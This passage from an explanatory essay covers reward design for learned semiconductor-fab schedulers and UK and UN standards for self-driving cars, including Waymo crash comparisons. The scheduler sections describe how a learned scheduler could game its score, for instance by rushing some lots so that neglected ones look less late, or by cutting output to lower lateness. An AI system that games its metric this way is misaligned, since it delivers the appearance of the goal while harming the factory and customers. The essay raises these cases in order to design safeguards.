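A dispatcher doesn't control how many new lots enter the factory, so it can't build up queues without limit. But it can favour lots with quick steps. Six lots with ten-minute steps add six times as many moves as one lot of the same size with a one-hour step. If quick lots keep arriving, the slow one may wait indefinitely.

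The best scheduler also changed where lots were in the factory. One of seven sections of the production route held 91% more lots than under first in, first out, while another held 21% fewer. Yeganeh and colleagues interpret this as a change in the balance of work, but lots could also have been piling up in front of a slow group of machines. The averages are consistent with both explanations. The reward left out due dates, which Yeganeh and colleagues suggest adding as a constraint, so the 20.7% doesn't measure on-time delivery to customers.

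### One very late lot or ten slightly late ones

Anyone who adds lateness to the score must decide how to measure it. Suppose one schedule delivers one lot 9 hours late and another delivers ten lots 1 hour late each.

| Measure of lateness | One lot, 9 hours late | Ten lots, 1 hour late each | Better schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 9 | 10 | One lot |
| Number of late lots | 1 | 10 | One lot |
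| Longest delay | 9 | 1 | Ten lots |
| Sum of squared hours | 81 | 10 | Ten lots |

The second schedule is probably better if the ten lots go to different customers who can easily wait an hour, and the first if each late delivery stops a customer's assembly line. A count of late lots also gives no reason to finish a lot that is already late, just as a speeding rule that ignores how far a car is over the limit gives no reason to slow down slightly when the car would still be speeding.

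For the SMT2020 factories, Tassel and colleagues combined the count with the length of the delay. Each late lot costs

w · (p + delay),

where w is the lot's priority and p is a fixed charge for being late at all. The score then averages the costs within each type of lot. The size of p can decide which lots are late. Compare one lot that is 20 units late with three lots of the same type and priority that are 2 units late each. With p = 10, the single lot costs 30 and the three lots cost 36, so the scheduler should delay the single lot. With p = 5, the costs are 25 and 21, and it should delay the three. In their experiments, lowering p from 10 to 5 put fewer lots on time but shortened the average cycle time.

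The score also counts lots that are still in production. Otherwise, a scheduler could improve its score by never finishing its most overdue lots, and leave the factory in a bad state when the test ended. The score estimates when each unfinished lot will be done, based on how long finished lots of the same type took. If a lot needs 10 more days of processing and finished lots took three times their processing time, the estimate is 30 days. If that lot is due in 25 days, it already counts as 5 days late. A scheduler can still exploit this estimate by rushing some lots through and neglecting others of the same type. The rushed lots lower the average for finished lots, which makes the neglected ones look less late.

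The learned scheduler did much better than the critical-ratio rule on ordinary lots, which make up most of production.

| Ordinary lots | Critical ratio | Learned scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Few products: on time | 0% | 45% |
| Few products: cycle time | 70.8 days | 52.2 days |
| Many products: on time | 0% | 56% |
| Many products: cycle time | 52.3 days | 44.2 days |

The improvement did not harm urgent lots, which did about as well as before or better. But the rule used for comparison never delivered an ordinary lot on time, so it was easy to beat, and a real factory would probably have changed its due dates or started fewer lots. The reported 16.7% reduction in total cost for the factory with few products is also relative to critical ratio, although first in, first out had a lower cost there. Compared with first in, first out, the reduction is 12.7%.

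### Protecting the other goals

A scheduler that learns to reduce lateness may do so by producing less. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, tried to prevent this in a project led by Infineon. Their first cost function compares the lateness of finished lots with their lateness under the existing dispatching rules. If the scheduler's output falls below that of the rules, the cost is multiplied by ten and by the ratio of the rules' output to the scheduler's. A scheduler that finishes even slightly fewer wafers would therefore have to cut lateness by more than 90% to score better than the rules. A similar penalty applies if unfinished lots fall further behind schedule.

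This function didn't give satisfactory results on Infineon's own factory data, where it was much harder to maintain output. They replaced it with

cost = (new lateness / old lateness) · (old output / new output)²,

where lateness now includes unfinished lots. As with the comparison between driving and staying parked, one can work out where two outcomes tie. A 1% loss of output cancels a 2% reduction in lateness, and a 10% loss cancels a 19% reduction. A schedule with 10% fewer wafers and 25% less lateness would thus score better than the existing rules, which the factory's managers might not accept.

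The paper also gives the formula for total lateness backwards, as due date minus completion time. A scheduler that minimised this number would deliver every lot as late as possible. The definition in the text is correct, and the software presumably followed it, since lateness fell in the tests.

Some goals are better enforced as constraints than included in the score. Wafers can corrode if they wait too long after certain steps, so Yeganeh and colleagues filter the scheduler's choices to exclude any lot that would break a limit on waiting time. A supervisor forbids some moves on a production line in much the same way.

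Putting time-sensitive lots first in the queue doesn't guarantee that they meet their time limits. In SMT2020, some etching steps have to be followed by the next step within a set time. Lots under such a limit go ahead of all others, even if the learned scheduler ranks them lower. But if the limit is four hours and the next machine already has six hours of equally sensitive work waiting, this priority doesn't help. The factory would have to check the next machine's queue before starting the etching step.

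Planners can also correct a schedule when they know something the score leaves out, such as a customer who is about to run out of chips. They can't review a decision every four seconds, but they can mark a lot as urgent, and the SMT2020 rules then move it ahead of ordinary lots at every machine. This works only while few lots are urgent. If planners mark half the lots as urgent, those lots mostly compete with each other.

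None of these experiments let planners override the scheduler, so they don't show whether overrides would improve the results. Tassel and colleagues expect that operators would need convincing to follow a system whose reasoning they can't see, especially when its choices look wrong. The operators would sometimes be right, because the scheduler has no data on which lots are still on other machines. It can't keep a machine free for an urgent lot that will arrive in ten minutes, and may start a six-hour routine job instead.

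### Testing in a simulated factory

Engineers can test a target in a simulated copy of a factory before it affects real lots. They can run a scheduler for several simulated months and measure everything they care about, including goals that the reward leaves out. For example, they could rerun Yeganeh and colleagues' scheduler in the same simulator and record every missed due date.

Test runs are also necessary because the error that a learning program minimises in training poorly predicts its performance. Yeganeh and colleagues compared versions of a program from several stages of one training run. The version with the lowest error, 1.8, raised throughput by 17.2%, while a version with an error of 5.8 raised it by 17.9%.

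The results of such tests depend heavily on the simulated factory. Stöckermann and colleagues ran five simple rules on Minifab, a model with five machines, and on SMT2020, where the rules only broke ties between lots with equal urgency, time limits and set-up. The table gives each result as a percentage of the highest value in its column.

| Rule | Minifab: wafers finished | Minifab: lateness | SMT2020: wafers finished | SMT2020: lateness |
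|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| Critical ratio | 99.5 | 68.2 | 98.3 | 2.4 |
| Earliest due date | 99.2 | 73.5 | 91.3 | 25.3 |
| Shortest remaining time | 100.0 | 61.5 | 81.8 | 87.8 |
| Shortest processing time | 98.8 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 100.0 |

Picking the lot with the least work left was the best rule in Minifab on both measures. Compared with the first-in, first-out rule, it led to 18% fewer finished wafers and 27 times as much lateness in SMT2020. Shortest processing time did even worse in SMT2020, although it raised throughput by 13.9% in the STMicroelectronics simulation. These results don't contradict each other, because the factories differ, but they are a reason to check finished wafers as well as moves before relying on a gain in throughput.

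Learned schedulers also gained less as the simulations became more realistic. In Minifab and SMT2020, Stöckermann and colleagues reduced lateness by more than 10% and raised output by several percent. With Infineon's data, the best improvements were 4% for lateness and 1% for output. The real factory makes more than ten times as many products as SMT2020, and many of its machines can perform only some of the steps that others in their group can. The existing rules were also harder to beat because experts had tuned them for each group of machines. Even a 1% gain would be worth a lot of money. But when the researchers tested a trained scheduler on different workloads, it always did slightly worse than the existing rules on at least one workload, for lateness and for output.

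How good a scheduler looks also depends on what it is compared with. In a dissertation at TU Dortmund, Rinciog tested a scheduler based on AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. The scheduler did slightly better than simple priority rules but did not beat stronger methods that search through possible schedules.

A test also has to last long enough to reveal stuck lots. Yeganeh and colleagues evaluated their schedulers over 90 shifts, or about a month at three shifts a day. If lots take 50 to 70 days, as in SMT2020, a lot that enters the factory on the first day and then gets stuck wouldn't be overdue by the end of the test. Tassel and colleagues simulated six months and repeated each test with 100 different sequences of random events such as breakdowns.

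All of these results come from simulations, though some used data from a working factory. Stöckermann and colleagues call for careful validation before anyone uses such a scheduler in real production. A factory could first have the scheduler make recommendations while the existing rules stay in control. Planners could then examine the cases where the two disagree and look for goals missing from the score. To measure the effect on output and lateness, the factory would eventually have to follow the recommendations, perhaps first in one group of machines with a limit on how many lots may wait there.

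## The legal standard of a careful and competent driver

Factory managers can choose their scheduler's targets, but lawmakers decide how well a car must drive on public roads. British lawmakers have chosen a general standard over a full set of rules. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally" with nobody monitoring the road. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act contains no following distance, braking rate or figure for acceptable risk.

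The British government has to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. A fleet could achieve the first aim without achieving the second if its cars rarely crashed but drove so cautiously that people behind them overtook in dangerous places.

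### From the statement to penalties

The Act divides the work into four steps:

1. The Secretary of State drafts the statement, and both Houses of Parliament vote on it. Until they approve it, the Secretary of State can't authorise any vehicle.
2. The Secretary of State assesses each vehicle or type of vehicle, with particular regard to the statement. The authorisation names the places and circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself, much like an operational design domain. A company takes responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to standard.
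3. Once vehicles are on the road, the Secretary of State monitors them, looks into incidents and publishes a yearly report on how well they live up to the principles.
4. If a vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer meets the test, the Secretary of State may restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government can also fine the company, or order it to compensate people or to make similar infractions less likely.

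If an incident exposes a gap in the principles, the government can revise them without a new Act. A revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it.

None of this was in operation in late 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, contains a draft of the statement. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation closed on 9 September, and the whole system should be in place in the second half of 2027. The industry body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December.

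The draft sets a standard "equivalent" to that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Under the draft's ten principles, vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave predictably. They should also improve safety for everyone, take particular care around vulnerable people, respond safely to the emergency services, stay within their design limits, and suit the country they drive in.

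Unlike a rulebook, the draft doesn't rank these principles. If a child runs into the road and the car can avoid the child only by crossing a solid white line into an empty lane, obeying road markings conflicts with avoiding harm. The general standard settles this case, because a careful and competent driver would cross the line. It helps less when careful drivers would disagree.

### Why not a digital highway code

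The alternative is a digital highway code, which would restate the rules of the road as exact instructions for machines. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission discussed the idea in 2018, early in the review that led to the Act. They asked, for example, whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, break the speed limit or edge forward through a crowd of pedestrians.

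An exact code would need a complete answer to each question. If a car may mount the pavement to let a fire engine pass, the code has to specify how far away pedestrians must be, how fast the car may go and what it should do if its sensors can't see behind a parked van. The Commissions doubted that anyone could write such rules in advance for every situation. They preferred that regulators and developers work out together how the existing rules should apply. The translators of German traffic law also had difficulty with vague legal terms, though they could express many simpler rules exactly.

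An open standard covers situations that rule-writers didn't foresee. A careful driver doesn't pull over while a person is trapped under the car or drive into floodwater of unknown depth, so both actions fall short of the standard even if no rule mentions them. A manufacturer also can't defend a car that follows the wording of a rule but defeats the rule's purpose.

But an engineer can't test software against the words "careful and competent", because they don't determine whether the gap at 72 km/h should be 36 m or 56 m. Members of the public also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous in workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport. As under the European rules on safe distances, the manufacturer still has to write the detailed specification, and it may find out only after someone has been hurt that the regulator disagrees. With authorisation, the regulator makes part of that judgement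 before the car goes on sale.

### The United Nations regulation

International rules take a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved rules for automated driving systems in two forms. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, can each decide whether to adopt.

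The binding version was not yet in force in early December. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would take effect within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, supports the later date, because the regulation counts as adopted six months after the notice, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

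The regulation requires a car to be free of unreasonable risk and, "as a general concept", at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The car must also obey traffic law, avoid collisions and respond safely when it can't continue. The manufacturer needs an audited system for managing safety, credible test methods, equipment that records data and a way to monitor its cars in use. In Britain, a car would have to meet these requirements before authorisation.

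These are mostly duties to produce evidence. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China's representative said its national regulation would add more detailed provisions.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls it the "center of gravity" of the draft rules. For floods, part of one might look like this:

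- **Claim:** the car poses no unreasonable risk on roads that may flood.
- **Argument:** it detects standing water and stops unless it can tell that the water is less than 10 cm deep.
- **Evidence:** results from a test track, simulations of stopping on fast roads, and records of how the cars behaved in past storms.

The manufacturer, not the regulation, sets the 10 cm figure and has to defend it. The authority can ask why it isn't 5 cm, and can demand a demonstration, an audit or more tests. This exposes assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden in the software, such as the claim that the sensors can measure depth at night.

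A safety case, like a specification, can still be incomplete. If nobody includes a claim about police hand signals, the case will not appear to lack evidence about them. An experienced auditor who has seen other companies' cases might notice the omission, but another might not. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, an omission that one authority misses can affect roads in many countries. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

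### Reference drivers and driving examiners

A manufacturer has to explain how it interprets "competent and careful". A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes two ways to do this: comparing the car with a reference driver, or assessing the car's behaviour. The proposal doesn't presume that either is better.

A reference driver is a model of how a good human driver would respond in a given situation. The guidance to the older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes one for when another vehicle cuts in. Once the other vehicle has clearly begun to move across, the modelled driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

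When a vehicle travelling at a steady 10 m/s cuts in ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the model driver starts to brake, by another 5.5 m while the braking builds up, and by another 3.9 m before the speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a crash if the initial gap is more than 21 m, and an automated car must do the same. With a gap of 15 m, the model driver would crash, so the collision counts as unavoidable under the standard, even though an automated car that responded in 0.3 s would need only 12.5 m.

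This gives engineers an exact test, but it leaves out part of what makes a driver careful. A person who sees an indicator flashing or notices that the next lane is about to end may slow down early. Slowing by 2 m/s beforehand would reduce the necessary gap from 21 m to 16 m. Because the model only reacts, a car can pass the test despite a crash that a careful driver would have prevented. The model also covers only one kind of situation, and each of the others needs its own.

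British officials favour assessing behaviour. The driving-test agency and the vehicle-approval authority have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for human candidates, and intend to use it first in commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for lane-keeping systems and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

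Examiners can judge things that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a car hesitates too long at a junction. But a driving test for people can be short because the examiner can assume a lot about them. Someone who handles pedestrians and roundabouts sensibly will probably also know not to follow a row of cones into a building site. Software that passes the same test may still make that mistake, so it needs a much longer test that covers more unusual situations.

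### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

The Law Commissions considered three possible standards for automated cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The second resembles the idea of responsibility in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Everyone who responded agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

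The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, partly because small British trials could not show whether a car had met it. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with serious injuries in its American cities at 0.21 per million miles. A new fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, which would take fifty cars almost six years at 50,000 miles a year each.

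Waymo has driven far enough for such comparisons. The latest peer-reviewed one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It sorts crashes into eleven types and compares Waymo's rates with human benchmarks. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, with the same reduction for motorcyclists. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

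Waymo has since published figures for more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026. EVwire's *Waymo safety update* (2026) reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, or 45 fewer than expected. This implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 48. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82% and 99%. Deaths are rarer still, averaging a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads, so even 220 million miles is too few to establish much about them.

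These results depend on several choices:

- **Which crashes count.** An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes. People often don't report minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing from the human figures.
- **Where the cars drive.** Waymo's human benchmark is 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A fleet in Phoenix that crashed exactly as often as the local drivers would look twice as safe if compared with the overall figure of 0.21.
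- **Which cars people drive.** Newer cars have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for injuries were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars.

Waymo's researchers did the main study, and Waymo supplied the data for the insurance comparison. Results for Waymo's cars also don't show how safe other companies' cars are. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. But a small share of crashes at junctions could mean that a car handles junctions well or that it crashes often elsewhere.

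The average driver is also the wrong benchmark for the British standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such people did a tenth of all driving and caused half of the serious crashes, everyone else would have a serious-crash rate 44% below the average. A fleet that was 30% better than average would then be worse than a careful driver. Waymo's fleet, at 85% better, would fall short only if that tenth of the driving caused more than 86% of the serious crashes.

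The draft British principles are meant to correct for this. Under them, any human data should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. Nobody has a ready-made dataset like this, since crash records don't show how many miles careful people drive without crashing.

### Good averages and broken rules

A low crash rate doesn't prove that a car obeys every rule. Waymo's rate was low throughout the months when its cars were passing stopped school buses. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 40 million in ten weeks. Over that distance, it would have 8.4 serious-injury crashes at the human benchmark rate and 0.4 at Waymo's rate of 0.01 per million miles. If a fault made the cars break a rule 100 times, with a one in 1,000 chance of seriously hurting someone each time, the expected number of serious-injury crashes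 would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and the advantage over human drivers would fall from 95% to 94%. That change would be too small to detect in the crash figures, even though all 100 violations were dangerous and had the same cause.

An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. If a fleet prevents ten crashes between cars but causes two extra crashes with cyclists, the total falls by eight. Under the sixth draft principle, vehicles should therefore avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group.

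Conversely, a broken rule doesn't prove that a fleet is dangerous. Most of the drivers recorded on German motorways broke at least one formalised rule, and presumably nearly all of them arrived safely. At the same rates, human drivers covering Waymo's 4 million miles a week would have about three more serious-injury crashes than Waymo in four weeks.

Under the Act, the government needs to find only an acceptably low risk of infractions to authorise a vehicle, so an occasional infraction does not rule out authorisation. But a single infraction is enough to let the government act, without waiting for a crash or a change in the average infraction rate. It can order a fix, or narrow the authorisation and leave the rest of the service running.
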